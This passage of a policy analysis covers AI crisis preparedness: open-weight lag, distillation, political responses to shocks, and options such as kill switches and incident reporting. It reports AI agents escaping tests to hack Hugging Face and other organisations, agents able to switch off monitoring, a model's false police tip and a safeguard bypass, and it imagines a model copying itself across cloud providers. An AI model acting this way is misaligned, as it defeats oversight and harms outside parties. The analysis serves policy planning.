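Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones fairly quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months using METR's time horizons.

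The lag is longer on some tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and a planner worried about hacking should use that figure. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

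All these figures count from a closed model's public release, but companies may use their models internally for months before that. If a developer releases a model after four months of internal use and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after that release, a thief who steals the model on the first day has it eight months before the equivalent appears, compared with four months for a thief who steals it on release day.

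Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might send a leading model a million questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This does not copy the weights, and the company still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. It also needs access to the outputs, so outsiders cannot normally distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

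*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American developers have warned the authorities about distillation, while China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but stopping a rival from buying other customers' conversations with a model is harder. Written-out reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows how a model reached its answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security researchers at Xint found a flaw that let them move such reasoning between OpenAI's models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

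Distillation is better modelled as a shorter normal lag, perhaps six months instead of eight, than as a sudden shock. Subtracting it from a published open-weight lag would count it twice, because that lag already includes any distillation that has taken place.

### Remote access to chips

A new US rule could leave some model thieves with few chips instead of many. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) wants to stop companies from using such rentals to get around its limits on chip shipments.

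According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November 2026 if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

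The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A three-terabyte model, the size assumed in AI 2027, would fill the memory of at least 38 of them, so a thief could run about 20 copies without reaching the threshold, each handling many requests at once. That could support a serious hacking campaign, but not the hundreds of thousands of automated researchers that OpenBrain runs.

The rule also does not remove chips already in China, and a thief could hide behind a front company or divide the work among unlinked data centres. A planner might therefore assume slower research by a Chinese thief after February 2027, but should still expect the thief to be able to use the stolen model for attacks.

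## Modelling how politics responds to a shock

After a theft or a serious incident, a government might pass a law, ask companies for promises, spend more on AI or do nothing. The choice can matter as much as the shock, so a scenario writer needs to justify it. Political scientists have long studied why some disasters change policy while equally bad ones do not.

### Policy windows and focusing events

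In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When all three come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible becomes possible. The people who benefit are usually those Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

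Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the shocks themselves in the 1990s. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot settle the matter quietly first. Birkland compared American policy after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on who was organised to use it to press for change. Scientists and engineers pressed for better protection after earthquakes, but there were few such advocates after hurricanes.

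The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska fits both theories. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

| What to specify | Question for the scenario writer | Answer for the *Exxon Valdez* |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Who sees the harm, and how soon? | Television viewers saw oil-covered birds and otters within days |
| Policy | Which proposal is already written? | Congress had argued over oil-spill bills since the 1970s |
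| Politics | Who could block it, and what would that cost them now? | Few politicians wanted to defend the oil industry |
| Advocates | Who will keep pressing when the news moves on? | Environmental groups and Alaskan fishermen |

Both theories are easier to apply after an event than before it. An analyst who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a proposal that was ready and a mood that favoured it. The writer should therefore answer these questions before deciding how the scenario ends.

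### Three crises compared

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British policy institute, apply similar ideas to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They argue that binding international rules for AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States doesn't want to restrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis might change this by making inaction too damaging.

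One study examined three past crises and identified four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules. The first was the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed in all the major economies at once. The second was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. The third was COVID-19.

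| Factor | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A shared danger whose causes experts understood | An attack that could hit anyone, including hospitals | A disputed origin, with governments blaming each other |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers | Britain's new cyber security centre had technical credibility | The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice |
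| Existing channels | The G20 and national regulators | Informal contacts between experts, but no international body in charge | A health organisation that was already weak |
| Aligned incentives | All major economies were losing money | Companies and officials both wanted the attack stopped | Countries competed for vaccines |
| Result | New banking rules at home and internationally | Reform in Britain, little internationally | No strong international system |

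The comparison can't show which factor matters most, because the financial crisis had nearly all of them and the pandemic had almost none. It does show that widespread harm alone does not ensure a successful response, since COVID-19 hurt every major power. The response to WannaCry counts as a success in Britain and a near-failure internationally, so a scenario should give separate outcomes for each level of government.

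The nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 make a closer comparison, because both received the highest severity rating and the International Atomic Energy Agency existed both times. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months, but Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl had spread fallout across Europe while the Soviet government kept silent, and no treaty required it to warn its neighbours. By 2011, a treaty required such warnings. A crisis is therefore more likely to produce a treaty when it exposes a specific problem that a treaty could fix.

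### What makes a warning shot work

Some people expect that a warning shot will eventually persuade governments to restrain AI development. AI governance researchers have published criteria for one that would succeed:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It is timely, so a response can still prevent the larger danger.
- It is visceral, so people feel it and do not merely read about it.
- It is sudden, because people get used to gradual change.
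- It is unexpected enough to change minds.
- People attribute it to AI.
- They turn against further AI development instead of demanding more of it.
- A suitable policy is ready.

Many of the disasters people imagine fail at least one of these tests. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI had contributed. Scientists would also use AI to develop vaccines, which would be an argument for more AI. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the public might blame the hostile state behind it and want better AI for defence. If a disaster had an 80% chance of passing each of the eight tests, given that it passed the others, it would have only a 17% chance of passing them all.

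That figure may be too pessimistic, because a response can succeed without meeting every criterion. The criteria also describe an event that leads to restraint on AI development itself, but governments might respond to a less dramatic event with narrower measures, such as testing rules.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why a clear warning might never come. An AI weak enough to fail visibly could not kill everyone. People could therefore treat its failure as a problem with that one system, and developers could even present a smarter AI as the solution. A superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. Each new incident also seems less newsworthy than the one before.

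The essay adds that societies often draw the wrong lesson from a shock. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could similarly use a minor AI accident to do it.

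The argument is strongest for dangers that less capable systems cannot display. It is weaker for dangers that grow gradually, such as AI agents breaking out of tests, because people can see and respond to early versions.

### Acting without a warning shot

Others reply that leaders may act without a disaster. If they came to believe that AI could kill everyone, themselves included, they might treat it like the threat of war rather than an ordinary regulatory question. Job losses, appeals by scientists or minor incidents could also build support for action. States have acted early in the past, agreeing to keep military bases out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, before a disaster in either place.

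Nuclear weapons are the closest example to AI, since governments took them seriously before anyone had exploded one. But the American government responded by building the bomb, largely for fear that Germany would get it first, and its 1946 plan for international control failed. Antarctica and orbit were easier cases because the superpowers had less to give up there. A scenario in which leaders act early should therefore also explain why they choose restraint over racing.

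### When a shock speeds up a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead and that its missiles could soon reach them. Within a year the United States had founded the space agency NASA and a military research agency, and Congress had voted money for teaching science and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had sought such funding for years, and Sputnik gave them a policy window. President Eisenhower had secret evidence that the country was not as far behind as people feared, but he failed to calm the public.

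Sputnik meets most of the criteria for a warning shot. It was sudden, surprising and easy to attribute, and policies were ready. But people saw a rival's technology as the danger, so they demanded more of their own. In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

A capability jump abroad or the theft of a model could easily start such a race. An accident in a country's own laboratory is less likely to start one, though officials may still conclude they need better AI to defend against accidents. The writer should therefore decide whom the public blames in the first week, and whether more spending looks like a remedy.

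### The official response from July to December 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a chance to test these ideas. OpenAI announced it on 21 July 2026, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

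#### The White House

More disclosures followed. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a very large number of cases. Three days later, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI).

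*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement on "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

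On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force. It has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's responsibilities (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) emphasises avoiding too many rules. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

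The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, the six companies are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

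#### The courts

On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone. Boone reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of misleading people about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

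#### The European Commission

The Commission's power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. By mid-October its AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 25 November a Commission spokesman confirmed that both companies had answered two rounds of questions, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. The second round covered how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

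On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might decide in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. But the law may not apply, because it exempts research and testing. 黃 quotes an Irish lawyer who considers the exemption clear. An unnamed Commission official argues that the law applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, and Hugging Face has European customers.

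### What the break-in caused

Events that follow a shock are not always caused by it. To judge whether a measure was, an analyst can check whether it was scheduled before the shock, what it addresses and what reason the people responsible gave for it.

| Response | Days after 21 July | What already existed | What the break-in probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | 12 | A date fixed in the 2024 AI Act | Nothing |
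| White House accord | 70 | A preference for self-regulation | The timing and part of the content |
| EU questions to companies | About 85 | The new powers | The subject |
| Nonprofits' suit | 114 | State law and company leaders' own warnings | Perhaps the timing |
| California's suit | 118 | State law on public nuisance | The investigation and the main allegation |

The evidence is best for California. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general started investigating after the attack. But the complaint also draws on later disclosures, such as OpenAI's finding in October that its agents could switch off monitoring.

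The evidence about what prompted the accord is indirect. Basu presents it as the government's response to a series of safety failures, and the break-in was only one of them. The accord's content fits that explanation, since the White House says in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the controls should keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in July. The controls are voluntary because the administration had long opposed strict regulation.

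Kingdon's theory fits this well. The incidents supplied the problem, outside audits were a familiar proposal, and the politics favoured a pledge over a law. The four Chatham House factors, which Wilkinson and colleagues had published four months before the break-in, also fit well. Governments and courts used existing powers, and each framed the problem to suit those powers, as one of self-policing in Washington, deception in California and risk assessment in Brussels. None of these responses was a binding international agreement, as one would expect when the harm fell mostly on a few companies.

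The criteria for warning shots predict less well whether governments will act at all. The break-in contributed to official action on two continents even though it was hardly visceral, since nobody lost power or got hurt. The criteria predict restraint better, because no government had stopped the development of more capable models.

The response was also slow compared with AI progress. Minimum standards are due 194 days after OpenAI's announcement. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow about 3.4-fold over that period, so the standards will apply to much more capable models than those that prompted them. In the accelerating case of the earlier take-off example, officials had 4.5 months of warning. A pledge after 70 days would have come in time, but standards after 194 days would have been about two months late.

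### Writing several responses to one shock

Suppose that in March 2028, AI agents that an American company is testing break into an electricity network and cut off power to four million people in the United States and Canada for two days. The scenario writer changes only the political conditions from one version to the next.

| Response | Conditions | The following months |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | The developer admits its role within days, a licensing bill is already before Congress, and both parties see votes in it | Congress passes the bill in July |
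| Voluntary promises | The cause is clear, but leaders fear slowing the industry and companies want to avoid a law | Companies sign a pledge in May and hire auditors in the autumn |
| A race | Officials first suspect a foreign state, and a rival's new model has just alarmed them | Congress pays for AI cyberdefence and loosens the rules for testing |
| Deadlock | The evidence is disputed, each party trusts different experts, and another crisis takes over the news | No law passes, but electricity companies set up their own inspectors |

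Even a political deadlock can produce something useful for the next crisis. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to no treaty, but American nuclear companies responded by founding an institute to inspect each other's plants. Nuclear operators worldwide copied the model after Chernobyl. A writer whose scenario includes two shocks should therefore check what came out of the first that politicians could use after the second.

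Timing matters as much as conditions. Suppose leaders stay willing to act for six months. A bill already before Congress might need four months and a new one ten, so only the existing bill can pass in time. In the race version, the outcome depends on the first week. By the time investigators clear the foreign state in May, Congress may already have signed contracts and promised jobs, in which case the spending continues even though the original reason for it no longer applies.

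Rough probabilities can show which condition matters most. Suppose there is an 80% chance that investigators identify the developer in time, a 50% chance that a workable bill exists, and a 40% chance that leaders support the bill if both of those conditions are met. The chance of binding rules is then 16%. If preparing a bill in advance raises the chance that a workable one exists to 90%, the chance of binding rules rises to 29%. If investigators were instead certain to identify the developer in time, it would rise only to 20%.

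Several responses can also happen at once. In 2026 the White House chose promises, California went to court and the Commission asked questions under a new law. In a realistic scenario for 2028, Congress might fund a race while Canada passes binding rules. The developer would then have to decide whether to move its tests to the country with fewer restrictions.

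## Choosing what governments should prepare

A government can act quickly in a crisis only if it has prepared some measures beforehand, but it can't prepare for everything. It has to decide which laws to draft, which teams to train and which agreements to seek, usually without knowing which shock will come first.

### Two ways to set priorities

Most governments rank risks by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. This works well for river floods, because officials have records of how often they happen. For AI, estimates of likelihood differ too much for the ranking to be reliable. If a disaster would cost £100 billion and experts put its chance at anywhere from 0.01% to 1% a year, the expected loss is anywhere from £10 million to £1 billion a year. The disaster could rank near the top or the bottom of the list,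 depending on which experts officials ask.

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A danger that arrives in February 2030 would therefore first enter the assessment in February 2028. A defence that takes three years to build would be a year late, even if work started that day.

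A high rank doesn't guarantee a useful plan either. Britain ranked pandemic influenza highly but planned for that one disease, although abilities such as large-scale testing would have helped against several.

Ranking still helps governments divide limited budgets, and a published estimate gives critics something to challenge. Planners who refuse to estimate likelihoods also make hidden judgements when they pick their scenarios. In the 2000s the US government used 15 planning scenarios to work out what abilities it needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the resulting list leaned heavily towards terrorism.

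In capability-based planning, which defence ministries have used for decades, planners start with what a government must be able to do and count the futures in which each ability would help. RAND researchers set out a closely related method, robust decision-making, in 2003. Analysts using it test each plan against many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the same future. In this invented example, each cell gives the total cost of preparation and damage in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

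| Plan | Slow progress | Serious incident | Fast take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 300 (180) | 1,000 (550) | 550 |
| Crisis team | 20 (20) | 120 (0) | 600 (150) | 150 |
| Full emergency programme | 200 (200) | 250 (130) | 450 (0) | 200 |

The crisis team is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it does not do badly in any of them. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a fast take-off is between 5% and 46%, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. That covers nearly all of the 15% to 48% range calculated earlier, so officials who disagree about how likely a fast take-off is could still agree on the team.

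### From scenarios to abilities

Mengesha and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in August 2026. They used four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three questions with two possible answers each. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This would give 32 scenarios across the four classes, but the finished library has slightly fewer. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe ones.

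They then listed 65 government abilities, each an action and a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. A rater judges every ability in every scenario on five criteria, of which three are yes-or-no gates and two are scales from 1 to 3.

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this ability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
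| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Side effects | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 (low) to 3 (severe) |

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to 200 rented machines at one cloud company. Six hours later the developer notices and tells the government. By the third day, copies are running at 20 companies in six countries. The ability to be rated is a government's power to order cloud companies to cut off the machines running the model.

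The rater looks for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and want to act, and the order could reach its target. Nobody knows about the need in the first hours, so that moment is hour six. The rater gives effectiveness a 3 because one order would stop every copy. The ability is necessary if the cloud company would not act on a request alone, and the rater writes down that assumption. The rater gives side effects a 2 because a hospital that shares the machines might lose its records for a day.

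For deployability, the rater asks whether an unprepared government could find the right company, establish its legal authority and get the order carried out before the order becomes less effective on the third day. It probably could not, so the government has to prepare this ability in advance.

Decision rules turn the ratings into priorities. The share of scenarios in which an ability passes a rule is its score under that rule.

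| Rule | Condition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Pass |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Pass |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Pass |
| Worst case | Load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Fail, if the threat is smaller |

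If the developer had not noticed until the third day, effectiveness might fall to 2, and the ability would no longer pass the decisive-only rule. Raters who agree about the ability itself can therefore score it differently if they imagine different timelines.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on 13 of the 65 abilities, using their own ratings, at most two for each ability. Mobilising government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries came first under nearly every rule. Such coordination helps in almost every crisis but rarely stops one, so it did not come first under the decisive-only rule, where mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployment passed in 32%.

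The team suggests that governments could act before they agree on a strategy, because most rules gave similar rankings. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five rules share the same effectiveness threshold, and the ranking changed under the fifth, which raises it.

Governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 abilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis would require and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), for which governments already have institutions. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. Preparing only half of them may therefore achieve very little.

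There are so few ratings that the numbers mainly illustrate the method. The scenarios lean towards severe events and fit the British government's Take-Off scenario much better than its Slow Burn. The method assumes a generally competent government, leaves out the cost of each ability, and gives no guidance on when to invest. Two of the recommendations are cheap enough to follow anyway. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check now whether its contacts at developers, cloud companies and allied agencies work. Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but no department is responsible for working out which ones an AI crisis would require.

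### The main options

The abilities on such a list depend on a smaller number of political choices, which suit different shocks and different moments.

| Option | Shock it suits best | When it works | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power to halt a system | Incident | While the system runs on known machines | A law and a tested way to shut the system down |
| Incident reporting | Incident or theft | In the first days | An office that can act on reports |
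| Crisis line | Incident or theft that involves another state | In the first hours | Named officials at both ends |
| Pre-drafted treaty | Incident that hurts several powers | In the following months | An agreed text |
| State control of a project | Capability jump | Before the most dangerous models exist | Legal authority, money and secure sites |
| Export limits | Capability jump | Before a rival has the model or the chips | Licensing staff and checks on users |
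| Threatened sabotage | A rival's capability jump | Before the rival's project succeeds | Good intelligence and a credible threat |

#### Emergency powers

The United States has already used something close to an emergency shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration's side described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

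HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a few vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, the people it was meant to help. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that no standards governed the decision.

The main objection is that officials could act on weak evidence or punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon was already in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the complaint in June came from another AI company. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a law can limit abuse better than improvisation does. He proposes graduated remedies, from a patch for a narrow flaw to an emergency order for an acute threat. An independent agency would check the claim within 72 hours,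 and the order would lapse unless the agency issued a written finding within 30 days. Seventy-two hours might be enough to test one specific claim if the agency had examined the model before release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended AI behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, or pay up to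 $20 million a day.

The bill has two gaps. First, it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the break-in, which began in a test. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Second, the bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to others. A laboratory that kept its only powerful model for its own research would not be covered unless the department changed the definition.

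California's plan goes further than the federal bill. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a power to order immediate shutdowns and another to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap addresses a capability jump before anyone is hurt, whereas the federal bill requires an incident first.

The British government rejected a shutdown power in September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain does little if the model keeps running elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). This is a strong objection to relying on a shutdown power alone. But the amendment described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have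 let ministers shut down data centres in Britain, which would still help if the dangerous system ran in one of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

A shutdown order cannot stop a stolen model running on a foreign state's own machines. One technical answer would be chips that run only with valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). These chips would need to be in most data centres before the theft, because otherwise the thief could run the model on older chips.

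#### Incident reporting

Reporting rules give officials information while they can still use it. The deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
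| EU code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | Incidents that could justify a shutdown order |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the first four. The proposed federal deadline is long for a law about emergencies. In the cloud example, the model spread to 20 companies in three days.

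A report is useful only if somebody can establish who is responsible, contain the system and repair the damage. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting laws are written as if an office that can do this already exists. The main objection to these laws is that companies can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would hardly have helped. Governments can also require companies to monitor their systems. They can make honest reporting less risky too, as the EU code does by stating that a report does not admit wrongdoing.

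#### Treaties and crisis lines

Governments can draft an agreement before they are willing to sign it. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an American-led draft to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. That draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling a draft's main obligations in advance, dividing the rest into modules that suit different crises, and relying on existing bodies for enforcement. A module on AI-assisted biological weapons could then go ahead even if countries were still arguing about military AI.

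Having a draft agreement ready would not make governments willing to sign it, and China would still object to inspections. The best response is to start with a duty that needs no inspectors, such as warning other states when a dangerous system has escaped. Governments agreed on a similar duty after Chernobyl.

Crisis lines require even less trust. Washington and Moscow set up theirs after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages had taken hours to arrive. During the Six-Day War of 1967, they used it to explain naval movements that the other side might have mistaken for an attack. After an AI-driven cyberattack, a government could use such a line to tell a rival that it had lost control of a system and was trying to stop it. The rival might suspect a lie or refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a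 call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical experts can reduce both problems, because experts can exchange evidence and may keep talking when ministers do not.

Wilkinson and colleagues would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and form joint response teams among allies. They want emergency powers to start automatically under conditions set in advance, with oversight by courts and parliaments. Automatic triggers save time, but a badly chosen one could activate the powers after a false alarm. Governments can limit the damage by letting the trigger start an investigation and requiring a separate decision for a shutdown.

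#### Emergency planning in China

A crisis line to Beijing would reach a government with its own plans for AI emergencies. In February 2025 China's National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China therefore has an official structure for AI emergencies, while Britain still treats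 AI mainly as a chronic risk.

The structure is incomplete because the guidelines are not binding and most existing rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers state in advance what they will do if a model fails them. This would strengthen the first two phases, which matter most for a system that nobody can withdraw after release.

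Chinese and Californian definitions of a catastrophe already overlap. A threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage is consistent with both the most severe tier of a Chinese disaster plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Negotiators could use a similar threshold for a duty to warn other countries, which would leave them one less point to dispute. But a warning based on that threshold would come too late for a theft or a capability jump, because neither causes casualties at first.

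#### State control of frontier projects

A government that considers a model too dangerous for a private company could take over the project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build general AI. The government could buy a developer, run a joint project with it, or leave it in private hands and control its security and major training runs. The government could then merge competing projects, vet their staff and delay a release without short-term commercial pressure.

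The government would need legal authority. President Truman seized most American steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful within two months because Congress had not authorised it. The government would also need to keep the researchers, who could resign.

Opponents of a national project mainly fear that it would concentrate power. A president who controlled the only superhuman AI might no longer need the consent of courts, soldiers or voters. Supporters reply that a handful of company executives would otherwise hold much the same power with less public oversight. That reply is convincing only if the law gives Congress, the courts and outside inspectors real access to the project. State control can end a race between domestic developers, but rival countries might treat the project as a weapons programme and speed up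 their own.

#### Export limits

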